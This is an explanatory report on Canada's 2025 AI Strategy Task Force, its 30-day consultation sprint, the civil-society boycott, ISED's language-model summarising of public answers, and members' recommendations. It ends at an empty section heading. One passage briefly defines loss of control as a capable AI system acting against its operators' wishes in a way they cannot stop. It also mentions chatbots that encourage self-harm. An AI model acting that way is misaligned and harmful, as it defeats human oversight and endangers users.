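# Canada's 2025 AI Strategy Task Force and its 30-day national sprint

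## Why the task force was created and who sat on it

The AI Strategy Task Force was a temporary group that advised the Government of Canada on what to include in a new national strategy on artificial intelligence (AI). Evan Solomon, the country's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence, named 26 people to it on 26 September 2025 and later added two more. Each member had October to collect ideas from professional contacts on one of eight themes. That month, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department in charge, also asked the public for its views. The government called the whole exercise a "30-day national sprint". According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the finished strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026.

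Critics complained from the first weeks that a month was too short to rethink national AI policy and that too many members came from the technology industry. Much of their suspicion stemmed from a failed law.

### Earlier strategies and a failed law

Canada launched the world's first funded national AI strategy in 2017. It was a science programme that provided C$125 million for the research organisation CIFAR and three AI institutes (Mila in Montreal, Vector in Toronto, Amii in Edmonton) to recruit and keep top researchers. *Canada launches a new task force to update its AI strategy* (Hemmadi, 2025) describes the funding that followed. In April 2021 the government renewed the programme with C$443.8 million, including C$185 million for turning research into products, and the updated strategy followed in 2022. The 2024 federal budget then pledged C$2.4 billion, about four times the two earlier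 rounds combined. Of that, C$2 billion was for computing capacity and C$50 million, or about 2%, was for a new Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

The government had less success with regulation. In June 2022 it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. According to *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025), AIDA would have required anyone who developed, provided or operated a "high-impact" AI system to assess and reduce its risks, keep records and disclose key information about it, or face fines and criminal charges. A new AI and Data Commissioner would have enforced these rules.

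A House of Commons committee heard 137 witnesses on the bill and received 113 briefs, many of them critical. One complaint was about how the government had drafted it. Drawing on government records, Attard-Frost describes a mostly closed-door process with selected industry representatives that largely excluded unions, marginalised communities and civil society groups. Amendments in November 2023 did not win the critics over. The committee was still reviewing the bill clause by clause when prorogation, the formal end of a parliamentary session, stopped it on 6 January 2025, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. As a result, when the government next asked for advice on AI, people were watching who got invited.

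Solomon took office in May 2025 with different priorities. In his first speech as minister, on 10 June, he said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and towards the economic benefits of AI, the Canadian Press reported. He planned to focus regulation on privacy and data protection. He argued that international attempts to constrain AI had not worked, that the United States and China did not want limits, and that it would be a waste of time for Canada to act alone. He said in June that AIDA was "not gone", but by September he had ruled out reviving it wholesale. He also wanted the government to buy from and support Canadian firms, and named Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models. Cohere signed an agreement with Ottawa in August to work on AI in the public service, and its chief AI officer was on the task force a month later.

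### The timetable and the case for speed

Solomon announced the plan on 24 September at ALL IN, a conference in Montreal. The Government of Canada's *Ministers Joly and Solomon meet the future of AI at ALL IN* (2025) describes the conference as an initiative of Scale AI, one of the country's federally backed innovation clusters. Solomon expected about 20 members at the time, but he named 26 two days later at the Empire Club in Toronto.

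According to the launch release, available in Motion and Mechatronics' *Government of Canada Launches AI Strategy Task Force and Public Engagement* (2025), the sprint would run from 1 to 31 October, and in November the members would submit the "bold, practical ideas" they had gathered. Solomon promised the strategy itself by the end of 2025. Digital Journal's *Canada launches AI Task Force with 30-day sprint for national strategy*, citing one member's organisation, gave the due date as 1 November, one day after the consultation was to close.

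It is unclear how far ahead of the old schedule this was. Global News' *Ottawa planning 'refreshed' AI strategy, minister says* (2025) quotes Solomon at ALL IN as saying "almost two years", while BetaKit's *Canada will update AI strategy a year ahead of schedule* gives one year. BetaKit seems closer, because Solomon also said at the conference that the strategy had been due at the end of "next year", meaning 2026. The June 2026 release therefore missed the new timetable but was still ahead of the old one.

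Solomon wanted to move quickly because he thought slow policy would be out of date on arrival. In remarks quoted in BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada's AI Task Force*, he said governments too often suffer from "pilot-itis" and "committee-itis", meaning endless trials and endless talk. Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, told the Canadian Press that 30 days for a national AI strategy was "almost unheard of", but that he liked the urgency because the technology was moving fast and Canada was not keeping up. The same story, on CKOM, cites a paper from the C.D. Howe Institute, a think tank, that ranked Canada second in the world for top-tier AI researchers but only 20th among OECD countries for AI adoption in 2023.

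Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called the sprint "a mad rush to a largely predetermined conclusion" in *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy*. She inferred this from the choice of members, which leaned clearly towards rapid adoption, but that doesn't prove the outcome was decided in advance. AIDA's history gives only partial support to Solomon's case for moving faster. The bill spent two and a half years in Parliament, but its critics traced many of its troubles to the narrow consultation at the start.

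### The eight themes and the 28 members

The government assigned each member to one theme. The table below follows the final list on the Government of Canada's *AI Strategy Taskforce* page and sorts the members by where they worked.

| Theme | Business and investment | Universities | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | Diane Gutiw (CGI) | Gail Murphy (British Columbia), Michael Bowling (Alberta), Arvind Gupta (Toronto) | |
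| Adoption across industry and governments | Olivier Blais (Moov.AI), Cari Covent (adviser), Dan Debow (Build Canada) | | |
| Commercialisation | Louis Têtu (Coveo), Michael Serbinis (League), Adam Keating (CoLab) | | |
| Scaling companies and attracting investment | Patrick Pichette (Inovia Capital), Sonia Sennik (Creative Destruction Lab), Ben Bergen (Council of Canadian Innovators) | Ajay Agrawal (Toronto) | |
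| Safe AI and public trust | Joelle Pineau (Cohere) | Mary Wells (Waterloo), Taylor Owen (McGill), Doyin Adeyemi (Toronto, student) | |
| Education and skills | Alex Laplante (Royal Bank of Canada) | David Naylor (Toronto) | Natiea Vinson (First Nations Technology Council), Sarah Ryan (Canadian Union of Public Employees) |
| Infrastructure | Garth Gibson (VDURA), Ian Rae (Aptum), Marc Etienne Ouimette (policy consultant) | | |
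| Security | James Neufeld (samdesk) | | Shelly Bruce (Centre for International Governance Innovation), Sam Ramadori (LawZero) |
| **Total** | **16** | **8** | **4** |

Twelve of the 16 people in the business column clearly belong there, as they are executives, investors or, in Covent's case, a technology executive turned adviser. The other four are judgement calls. Bergen ran the Council of Canadian Innovators (CCI), which lobbies for technology companies. Debow chaired Build Canada, a policy group with roots in the technology industry, and had been a vice-president at the e-commerce company Shopify. Sennik ran a programme that helps start-ups grow. Ouimette is the hardest to place, because the government listed him by a board seat, an OECD expert group and a research affiliation at Cambridge. *Debow, Pichette and Pineau are among the tech leaders* (Hemmadi, 2025) instead describes him as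 the founder of Cardinal Policy and a former head of AI policy at Amazon Web Services.

Moving all four to the last column would cut the business share from 57% to 43%. Counting Agrawal, a professor who also co-founded the firm Intrepid Growth Partners, under business would instead raise it to 61%. Business is the largest group on any of these counts.

Members' backgrounds were also spread unevenly across the themes. The table lists nobody from a university, a union or a community organisation under adoption, commercialisation or infrastructure, although the adoption theme covered governments as well as industry.

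Four members were assigned to the theme of safe AI and public trust: Wells, a dean of engineering; Pineau, the Cohere executive; Owen, who directs a centre on media, technology and democracy; and Adeyemi, who was studying for a joint law and business degree. The University of Waterloo's *Dean Mary Wells named to high-profile task force on AI* (2025) confirms that there were three at the launch. Judging by their job titles, none of the four worked full time on the dangers of advanced AI. Ramadori came closest among the task force's members because he worked for LawZero, a non-profit that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded to work on AI safety, but the government assigned him to the security theme. Adding him to a count of safety expertise based on themes would bring it to only five of 28 members.

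The government already had an Advisory Council on AI, which had existed since 2019. In March 2025 it recast the council and set up a separate group on AI safety under Bengio. Hemmadi found little overlap between those bodies and the task force, although both of the council's co-chairs, Gutiw and Blais, sat on the task force. The government said the council would go on advising, including on how to carry out the strategy, while the task force had a "time-limited mandate". The minister had complained of committee-itis, so it was a little odd to create another committee, even a short-lived one.

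The government's instruction that members consult their own networks also drew criticism. Scassa thought it sounded "a lot like insider networking" and would tend to produce echo chambers. She added that because the members were private citizens, their conversations would probably leave no records that anyone could request under the Access to Information Act. If so, outsiders would have no easy way to check whom a member had listened to.

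### From 26 members to 28

The final list includes two names that were not on the September list, Ryan and Adeyemi. Ryan, a researcher at the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), was added first. By 7 October the Canadian Press counted 27 members, with a public sector union among the organisations represented. Scassa had complained when there were 26 members that the list included no experts on labour or the environment. Ryan's addition partly addressed the complaint about labour.

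CUPE acknowledged that it had a representative on the task force but still called the process rushed and tilted towards corporate interests. In a letter to Solomon in November, CUPE (2025) asked for researchers on AI and work, bias and privacy, and wrote that consultations without broader representation "lack legitimacy". This criticism carries more weight than it would from a group the government had left out, because an organisation with a seat had some reason to speak well of the process. Similarly, Blit approved of the speed and said he did not want to criticise the task force, but he too noticed the weighting towards industry and asked who would argue for investment in education and AI literacy.

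The second addition came out of a sharper dispute. Gideon Christian, who holds a research chair in AI and law at the University of Calgary, studies racial bias in AI. He counted 27 members, so Ryan had already joined, and none of them was Black. Christian wrote in the magazine Policy Options that he asked Solomon's office about this, and that it replied that it had "not received confirmation" that any member "self identifies as Black at this time". He then combined the portraits of all 27 into one picture and posted it on LinkedIn, where it received more than 100,000 impressions and hundreds of comments.

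Christian's argument was about harm as well as fairness. Facial recognition systems often misidentify Black people, which has led to false arrests, and policing software trained on biased crime records sends more police into Black neighbourhoods. He had watched every committee hearing on Bill C-27, hoping members of Parliament would discuss these harms, and had written to the committee when they did not. He saw the task force as the second time the federal government had left out the people with the most at stake.

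On 15 October he and other Black academics, professionals and allies sent an open letter to Carney and Solomon. The letter, which had 60 signatures, called for Black members with relevant expertise. The same day, the government quietly added Adeyemi, a Black law student, as a 28th member, according to *'A clear act of tokenism'* in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine.

The title of the magazine piece is Christian's verdict on the appointment. He objected to the timing and to the choice of someone without substantial AI expertise when Canada had many established Black experts, but said the student's inclusion was not the issue. In the same piece, Jake Effoduh, a law professor at Toronto Metropolitan University, said Black scholars were asking to contribute knowledge, not to be symbols.

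The letter alone probably didn't lead to the appointment, since a minister's office would have had to find, vet and invite someone within hours. A response to Christian's earlier inquiry and LinkedIn post would fit the dates better. Either way, the order of events makes it unlikely that the government had planned all along to have a Black member.

Greg Fergus, a Black Liberal member of Parliament, defended the choice in a reply to Christian's article. Fergus (2025) wrote that young people deserve a seat at the table, that the appointment was a valuable opportunity "regardless of the timing", and that Christian could have offered to mentor the new member instead of boycotting. He has a point about qualifications, since not every member needed technical expertise in AI. Naylor is a professor of medicine, and Bruce used to run Canada's signals intelligence agency. But both had long careers behind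 them, and Fergus did not explain why the government had chosen a student over the senior Black researchers Christian had in mind.

Solomon defended the list on the day he announced it, before this dispute began. He said that many people had wanted a place, that the membership was balanced in "all sorts of ways" and across the country, and that it "ain't going to be perfect". The aim was to be effective and open, and anyone not on the list could respond to the public consultation. In October his spokesperson again described the group as diverse by region and sector. The warmest welcome came from CCI, which said in a statement by Bergen, a task force member, that it had long called for this kind of collaboration between industry and policymakers.

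Christian made no submission to the public consultation because he did not want to lend "moral legitimacy" to the task force as it stood. He said he would contribute once the government meaningfully included Black voices. As the consultation closed, leaders of several social-sector organisations made a similar complaint in an open letter. According to Future of Good's *Canada's AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*, they called the task force "industry-dominated" and said it had almost no seats for Indigenous peoples, Black communities, newcomers or people with disabilities.

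## What the public consultation asked, who refused to take part and how the answers were summarised

The public consultation ran alongside the task force's work and was mostly an online survey, although ISED also accepted submissions by email. The survey was not easy to find. Scassa pointed out that the press release directed people to "Consulting Canadians", a Statistics Canada site, when the government probably meant its "Consulting with Canadians" page. The release didn't link to either.

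### The 26 questions

ISED asked 26 open questions under the same eight themes it had given the task force. Research and scaling companies had four questions each, and the other six themes had three each. The theme of safe AI and public trust was among those with three, although one of the security questions also asked about emerging risks from AI. *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), ISED's Summary of Inputs, reprints all the questions in an annex.

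Civil society groups accused ISED of using leading language, and some of the wording supports this accusation. ISED asked, "What supports would make our champions own the podium?" It also asked how to "build public trust in AI technologies while addressing the risks they present", which mentions the risks but assumes that people should trust AI more. ISED did not ask whether Canada should adopt AI faster, or whether there were areas where it shouldn't use AI at all. None of the 26 questions mentions job losses, human rights or energy use.

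ISED also put hints in brackets under the questions. The Canadian Bar Association's submission, *ISED Consultation on Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, reproduces them. The hints for the question about Canada's research edge included "first-mover advantage", and those for a question about engaging citizens included "balancing transparency with innovation". Others were more neutral, such as "drivers of public and business mistrust".

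The framing of the questions didn't stop the association, a well-prepared organisation, from saying what it wanted. It wrote that voluntary guidance "falls short", asked for a risk-based law covering both government and business, and said Canada should be ready to ban or pause uses such as live remote biometric surveillance. In its answers on research, it named AI safety as a particularly promising field for the country. The framing probably had more influence on people who had less time, or who wouldn't have thought to raise a subject that ISED hadn't mentioned.

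### Who answered

More than 11,300 people and organisations sent in over 64,600 answers, or about 5.7 each. That is about 22% of what ISED would have received if everyone had answered every question. Alex Kohut, who runs the polling firm North Poll Strategies, told the Canadian Press in a story on CJME that the questionnaire was long and its open questions were compulsory, so some people had probably given up. The low average fits that explanation. But the Canadian Bar Association left all three adoption questions blank, so respondents may have been able to skip themes they didn't care about.

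By ISED's count, 83% of respondents answered as individuals and 17% for an organisation. About half (52%) called themselves interested Canadians, 19% represented a business, 13% were academics or researchers, and 2% were privacy advocates or legal professionals.

These respondents chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of Canadians. People with strong views on AI, or a financial stake in it, had more reason to complete the survey than people who rarely think about it. Correcting for this is hard because most respondents told ISED little about themselves. Only 3,146 gave an age group, and 120 of those were under 25. Of the 3,132 who gave a location, 7.6% were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population.

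The sector figures can't show whether the technology industry dominated the responses. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, the web page that presents the results, reports input from more than 11,000 Canadians and then lists their sectors, starting with IT, technology and cybersecurity at 35%. But only 1,860 respondents named a sector, so the 35% is 645 people, less than 6% of everyone who took part. Respondents could choose several sectors, so the counts in ISED's table add up to 2,773 and the percentages to 149%, although the bottom row gives the total as 100%. The table may also include very few people who answered as individuals, because ISED had asked which sector "your organization" belonged to, and 1,860 is close to the number who answered for an organisation (17% of 11,300 is about 1,900).

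An opinion poll offers a rough comparison with the consultation. Kohut surveyed 1,687 Canadians online in the first week of November and asked which approach they would prefer the government to take. Sixty percent wanted it to be sceptical of AI and protect people from harm, and 40% wanted it to be supportive and make sure the economy benefited. The poll was not a random sample either, but it covered many topics, so people were less likely to have joined it because of their views on AI.

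### The groups that refused

On 24 October, a week before the deadline, Fenwick McKelvey of Concordia University asked fellow academics to sign a protest letter. *Public opposition to 30 AI Sprint / People's Consultation on AI* (McKelvey, 2025) describes the organisers as civil liberties and digital rights groups, along with individuals who had worked on AIDA. They sent the letter on the last day of the consultation, according to the date on the French text, *Lettre ouverte au ministre de l’Intelligence artificielle et de l’Innovation numérique* (Amnistie internationale, 2025). *CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation* (Centre for Free Expression, 2025) reports that 41 organisations and more than 120 individuals signed. Gideon Christian, who had campaigned for Black members on the task force, was one of the signatories.

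The English text, BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, takes its name from the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, which published it. The signatories made three complaints:

- **Speed.** They argued that Canada had to decide whether each use of AI justified its human, environmental and democratic costs, and that nobody could give a serious written answer in 30 days at short notice.
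- **Framing.** They said the survey put business and economic interests first and used leading language.
- **Membership.** They objected that the task force had no representatives of human rights or civil liberties groups, and that the communities AI harms most were largely missing from it.

They backed this up with ten categories of harm, including false fraud accusations by automated welfare systems, deepfake pornography, and the water and power that data centres use. They listed only harms that had already emerged, so the list leaves out the dangers of more capable future systems, a central concern for many AI safety researchers.

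The signatories demanded that the government extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, reconstitute the task force with more representative members, and rewrite the survey. Until then they would not "participate in and validate" the process. Some had given evidence on AIDA after what they considered a similarly flawed consultation, and the signatories wrote that they "have had enough". Ron Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, also stayed out. In Citizen Lab's *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?* (2026), he says he didn't want to "lend credibility to such flawed processes".

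ISED closed the survey on schedule. After the results came out, Scassa returned to the problem of time in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, arguing that short deadlines favour people with time and resources and are especially hard on civil society organisations, small businesses and anyone with heavy work or caregiving duties. CUPE made much the same point in its November letter, adding that marginalised communities need time to consult their own networks. Kohut also expected the survey to attract people in the industry who could fill it in during office hours.

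The government replied that turnout had been excellent and that Canada had to act quickly. Jordan Zed, a senior ISED official, told the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications (*Evidence*, 2025) that the 11,300 submissions were "a historic number". He conceded that the timelines were "ambitious" but said that Canada lagged on adoption and commercialisation while other countries had greatly increased their investment. Peter Wall, Solomon's director of communications, told the Canadian Press in January that the process was "broad and multi-channel". He said that besides the survey and the task force, the government had held targeted roundtables and kept talking to civil society, researchers and labour representatives.

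The turnout supports the short consultation window more than critics allowed. ISED's earlier consultation on copyright and generative AI ran from October 2023 to January 2024 and drew just over 1,000 written submissions, according to another official at the same Senate hearing. Its subject was narrower, but it shows that a longer window doesn't guarantee a bigger response. Scassa replies that nobody knows how many more people would have answered with extra time. Her stronger point is about who answers, which a large total doesn't address.

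The case for keeping the October deadline looks weaker in hindsight. ISED published the Summary of Inputs on 2 February 2026, the day the signatories had wanted the consultation to end, and the strategy followed on 4 June. If ISED had granted the extension and again taken three months to summarise the answers, it would have finished in early May, before the strategy came out. But in October Solomon still meant to publish the strategy by the end of the year, which an extension would have made impossible. ISED allowed more time for its next public consultation on AI, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), which runs for two months, from 23 July to 23 September, and includes a discussion paper to read first.

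### A partial boycott

OpenMedia, a digital rights group that signed the letter, sent Solomon its own submission five days after the deadline. OpenMedia (2025) explains that it was boycotting the survey's "biased questions" and offering instead 3,020 responses to a questionnaire it had put to its supporters in August. Almost 60% of respondents were more worried about AI's harms than excited about its benefits, and only 5% were more hopeful than concerned. These respondents were self-selected, like ISED's, and were supporters of a group that campaigns against surveillance, so the figures are no more representative than ISED's. ISED says it received close to 300 papers and letters outside the survey, but its Summary of Inputs doesn't list who sent them.

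One of CUPE's researchers sat on the task force, but one of its locals signed the protest letter under the union's French initials (SCFP 3535), and its national president later endorsed the rival consultation. Other groups chose persuasion over a boycott. In *Canada's AI—Our Voices, Our Future*, an open letter to Solomon and several other ministers, they asked for an inclusive strategy under the slogan "#AllHandsOnDeck not #SomeHandsOnDeck".

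### The People's Consultation on AI

The signatories of the protest letter had promised to hold their own consultation. The Privacy and Access Council of Canada, one of the signatories, said more than half of them had already committed to taking part. The People's Consultation on AI opened on 21 January 2026. According to the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group's statement *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026), the consultation welcomed anything from the results of a neighbourhood discussion to a detailed expert analysis. The organisers suggested questions but let people write about whatever they thought important, and provided guides for groups that wanted to hold local "micro-consultations". They later extended the deadline from 15 March to 23 March.

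The People's Consultation on AI received 65 submissions (Future of Good, *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*, 2026). The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association asked for mandatory equity and human rights assessments of AI in the public sector. The AI Ethical Futures Lab suggested taxing corporations that benefit from adopting AI. Several submissions discussed the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had deactivated the shooter's ChatGPT account over violent activities but had not told the police.

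Cynthia Khoo, a technology lawyer at the Citizen Lab, emailed the submissions on 30 March to Carney, Solomon and Mélanie Joly, the industry minister. Khoo asked for an acknowledgement and copied in three other ministers, an ISED director general, the clerks of five parliamentary committees, the Treasury Board's AI team and the Privy Council Office. Marita forwarded the email to a group that had written one of the 12 micro-consultation reports. Marita had browsed some of the other submissions and found that many raised similar issues, such as regulation, privacy, copyright and the environment (Marita, 2026, *Submissions from the People's Consultation on AI*).

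Sixty-five submissions is a small number compared with 11,300, even though some were made on behalf of whole groups and the organisers had no government department to publicise the exercise. They also gave people twice as long to respond, which may have produced more considered answers but did not by itself attract a large number of submissions.

The submissions also came late, eight weeks after ISED had published its summary. In April, Solomon told the news site The Logic that the strategy was "ready to go", so the submissions had only a few weeks to influence it before he considered it finished.

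### How ISED processed the answers

ISED used AI to read what the public had written about AI. Solomon said so in December, telling the public in The Canadian Press' *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy* (2025) that an in-house platform was translating and summarising the comments under Treasury Board rules. The Summary of Inputs gives the outline of the process:

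1. SimpleSurvey, a Canadian survey tool, scanned the answers for keywords, topics and sentiment (roughly, whether the writer sounded positive or negative).
2. ISED then ran the answers through its own "classification pipeline", which used four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned up the text and sorted it into a structured list of themes and subthemes.
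3. Human reviewers checked the work at several stages. ISED says the pipeline had "at least a 90% success rate" in putting answers into the right categories.
4. ISED drafted the Summary of Inputs from the pipeline's output, paraphrasing some of it and copying some of it directly.

ISED also consulted outside researchers, who suggested using the members' reports to help find minority opinions worth keeping. The department called the result "unbiased" and said it had taken months less than it would have with traditional methods.

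A 90% success rate would mean up to 6,460 of the 64,600 answers were put in the wrong category. If the errors were independent, a person who answered six questions would have a 47% chance of having at least one answer misfiled. Random errors would largely cancel out for the most popular themes, but the errors may not be random. Language models could have more trouble with sarcasm, or with long answers that make several points, and would then misfile answers from the same kinds of people more often. Errors could distort the counts of rare opinions most, because a view that appeared in 5% of answers would come up about 3,230 times, half the number of possible errors. ISED doesn't explain how it measured success or how many answers the reviewers checked.

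Blair Attard-Frost, the political scientist who wrote about AIDA's failure, criticised ISED in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* for not disclosing its prompts, its criteria for classifying answers, its validation methods or how much of the summary's text a model had written. Respondents couldn't opt out of having language models process their answers, and ISED didn't say whether it had screened out personal information or whether any data had left the country. The published dataset omits names but includes job descriptions and personal anecdotes that could identify people. ISED also called the project "Canadian-centred", although three of the four models came from American companies.

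Scassa gave ISED more credit because it had disclosed its use of AI, which she suspected other consultations had not done, and had published the raw answers alongside the members' reports. Publishing them let outsiders check the summary immediately instead of waiting for access to information requests, and she wanted this to become standard practice. In *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist compared the members' reports with ISED's account of them and found that the account smoothed over their disagreements.

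Both critics are right because they were discussing different things. Although anyone can now reanalyse the answers, people outside ISED cannot repeat the analysis that ministers received.

The summary is hard to use as evidence of what people wanted because it attaches almost no numbers to opinions. For example, it describes respondents as having "strongly emphasized" attracting talent, but BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* observed that it gives no figure for how many did so. ISED included criticism in the summary, such as calls for strict regulation of generative AI, deep scepticism about an AI bubble and worries about the environment.

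Scassa thought these demands faded by the end of the summary. She found requests for "meaningful regulation" and penalties throughout, but in the conclusions she found only "regulatory clarity", streamlined rules and a "general consensus" on softer tools such as audits and certification. Her reading slightly overstates the change, since the conclusions also mention strict liability laws under security. But they contain no call for a general AI law, and she found the consensus "rather convenient" for a government that was probably heading that way already.

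### Counting the words

In April 2026, BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* tried to supply the missing numbers by counting words related to four themes from the government's summary: economic growth, productivity, ethical harms and environmental harms. BetaKit staff used SketchEngine, a text-analysis tool, to find common terms in the answers, edited these into a list of keywords for each theme, and counted them with a short Python script. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries, words about harms in 34.6%, words about environmental harms in 27% and words about productivity in 21%.

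Further down, the same article gives 35% for economic growth and 32% for ethical harms. The first difference could be rounding. The second may arise because the 34.6% is for "AI harms" in general, but BetaKit doesn't explain the discrepancy. The article also switches between "entries", "responses" and "submissions", so it is unclear whether the percentages refer to answers or to people.

BetaKit's word count can't establish its conclusion that Canadians were as concerned about harms as they were excited about the economy. It would count a response dismissing promises of economic growth as hype towards growth, and a complaint that ethics rules were holding Canada back towards harms. Respondents also tend to repeat the words of a question, and ISED's questions included "ethically grounded", "risks", "industry" and "investment". One mentioned the "business enabling environment", which could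 inflate the environmental figure if BetaKit counted the bare word. But ISED asked nothing about environmental damage, so if the true share was near 27%, many people raised the subject unprompted.

The boycott could have affected these percentages too. If 160 signatories had each answered all 26 questions, they would have added only about 4,200 answers, or 6% of the total. Their supporters could have had a much larger effect. OpenMedia's August questionnaire alone drew 3,020 responses, more than a quarter of the number ISED received.

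## What the members' reports recommended, and what they said about safety

The task force never issued a joint text or voted on anything, so each recommendation is one member's view rather than the advice of the task force. Its 28 members wrote 32 reports, since some sent more than one, and ISED released them together as a zip file in early February 2026. The reports total 348 pages, or about 11 pages each. Members were given the same 26 questions as the public.

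The reports were due in November but were not released until February. Scassa took this as a sign that the timelines were "simply unrealistic", and pointed out that the public got no extension. But the members may not have been very late. Hemmadi's *Ottawa advised to choose champions and spend big to build AI industry* (2026) says they submitted their reports "late last year", so at least some of the delay came after that.

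### One diagnosis, many remedies

ISED used language models to summarise the reports, while BetaKit reporter Josh Scott read all 348 pages. In *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*, Scott found that although members disagreed about what to do next, they largely agreed that Canada was strong in AI research but poor at turning it into products, and that it lacked the computing capacity and capital to do better.

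One dispute was over whether the government should favour particular companies. Patrick Pichette of Inovia Capital wanted it to declare Cohere Canada's "national LLM [large language model] champion" and give it contracts worth over $1 billion each in defence and the public service. Hemmadi pointed out that Inovia is a major investor in Cohere. Michael Serbinis, who runs the health technology company League, proposed designating a handful of "Canadian global champions", which would get guaranteed government contracts and whose founders would get Solomon's phone number. He also wanted $9 billion in new investment funds, including a $5 billion sovereign wealth fund.

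Marc Etienne Ouimette argued for spreading AI widely through the economy. He wrote that Canada's AI future "will not be defined by a single moonshot project or regulatory move". He suggested changing the research tax credit, which companies could claim for chips used to train AI models but not for adapting those models to a particular industry. Ajay Agrawal, by contrast, proposed five moonshots, including one to cut the wait between a medical referral and treatment to a tenth.

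Members also disagreed about how Canadian the infrastructure had to be. In Hemmadi's *Ottawa must help speed up data centre build-out, AI advisors say* (2026), Ouimette calls a fully sovereign cloud "unattainable in the short or medium term", while Benjamin Bergen wants governments to be the first big customers for computing capacity built "as Canadian as possible". Adam Keating would offer "aggressive incentives" to companies such as OpenAI to build data centres in Canada. Ian Rae would also court foreign technology companies, but he wants a law requiring foreign cloud providers to give a Canadian entity operational authority over critical services.

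David Naylor, a former president of the University of Toronto, opposed creating new agencies for AI. He recommended a temporary, high-level group to study other countries' strategies and write a "superior integrated plan" for Canada. The task force was itself a temporary group advising on a national strategy, so his recommendation suggests he thought its work was incomplete. Many other members wanted new bodies, particularly those who wrote about safety.

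### Harm to users and citizens

"AI safety" can refer to at least three problems. One is harm to users and citizens, such as biased decisions, scams or a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Another is security, which means protecting AI systems and the country's infrastructure from attackers. A third is loss of control, in which a very capable AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it, possibly with catastrophic results. Most of the members' safety recommendations were about harm to users.

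Owen's *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, written with his McGill colleague Helen Hayes, argues that Canada could begin without a general AI law like AIDA. It could instead amend and reintroduce the Online Harms Act, which was aimed at social media, and the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, which had been part of the same bill as AIDA. Owen calls these "existing" frameworks, though Parliament had passed neither.

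The amended Online Harms Act would cover AI platforms as well as social media. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce it and could demand data from companies, audit their algorithms and impose penalties. Companies would have to assess and reduce risks before and after releasing a product, give children extra protection, and block material such as child sexual abuse images and intimate images shared without consent. Chatbots would need a protocol for users in crisis. An ombudsperson inside the commission would take complaints from the public.

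The amended privacy act would make companies label AI-generated content and disclose their sources, including training data. People would have a right to human review when an automated system made an important decision about them. They could also have their data deleted or moved to another service.

Owen starts from public distrust, citing surveys in which only 32% of Canadians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks and 85% wanted government oversight. He argues that if technical fixes don't make AI trustworthy, or people don't believe they do, trust has to come from institutions that can hold companies to account. The surveys show support for oversight in general, not for his commission specifically. He took most of the commission's powers from the old online harms bill and cited the relevant sections, so officials wouldn't have had to start from nothing. He had also advised the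 government on the policy behind that bill.

He acknowledges that the two acts "may at some point fall short and demand stand-alone AI regulation", and writes that passing them first would buy time for more public consultation. The commission would cover only social media and "consumer-facing AI", so it would probably not cover an AI system that a company used internally or a powerful model that a developer had built but not released.

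Mary Wells, Waterloo's dean of engineering, wanted something closer to the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk and bans the riskiest. She proposed "red lines" against deploying AI where a risk is too severe and too poorly understood, and a requirement for a human in the loop when AI agents do critical work. She also recommended an independent regulator, ombudsman or commissioner. BetaKit describes its job as monitoring the government's own use of AI, a much narrower role than that of Owen's commission.

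Hemmadi's *Canada’s AI task force is split on how to deal with the tech's risks* (2026) reports that Wells wanted mandatory ethics and bias training for developers, and would require firms to maintain codes of practice and audit documents. Osman's *Members of AI task force call for safety regulations* (2026) reports that she also wanted to keep under-18s away from AI companions and from systems designed to pass as human.

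Doyin Adeyemi, the law student whose late appointment critics had called tokenism, made some of the most specific proposals for regulation. She asked for bans on uses such as real-time biometric surveillance and systems that judge guilt. A new AI equity commission, with members from Black, Indigenous and other racialised communities, would enforce the bans and carry out audits. She also wanted an audit of how the federal government was using AI and whether it affected equality. For children, she recommended a law like California's SB 243, which makes chatbots remind young users that they aren't talking to a person.

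Adeyemi's report addressed many of Gideon Christian's fears about facial recognition and biased policing software. This suggests her seat was more than symbolic, though it doesn't resolve his complaint about how the government chose her.

Joelle Pineau of Cohere also wrote about trust, but treated distrust mainly as a danger to the industry. "We must aggressively tackle the negative public sentiment on AI," she wrote, or Canada would lose many of its investments to a backlash. Owen made a similar point about investment, but he thought the public had good reasons to worry and that the law should address them.

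Besides a publicity campaign, Pineau recommended a "taxonomy of risks", guidelines for how companies should evaluate and report them, and a federal unit to help departments write rules for their own sectors. The taxonomy would focus on risks that people can see and measure and that cause material harm. This approach would suit defamation or a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but not dangers that have yet to happen, unless the government also counted warning signs from laboratory tests.

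### Security against attack

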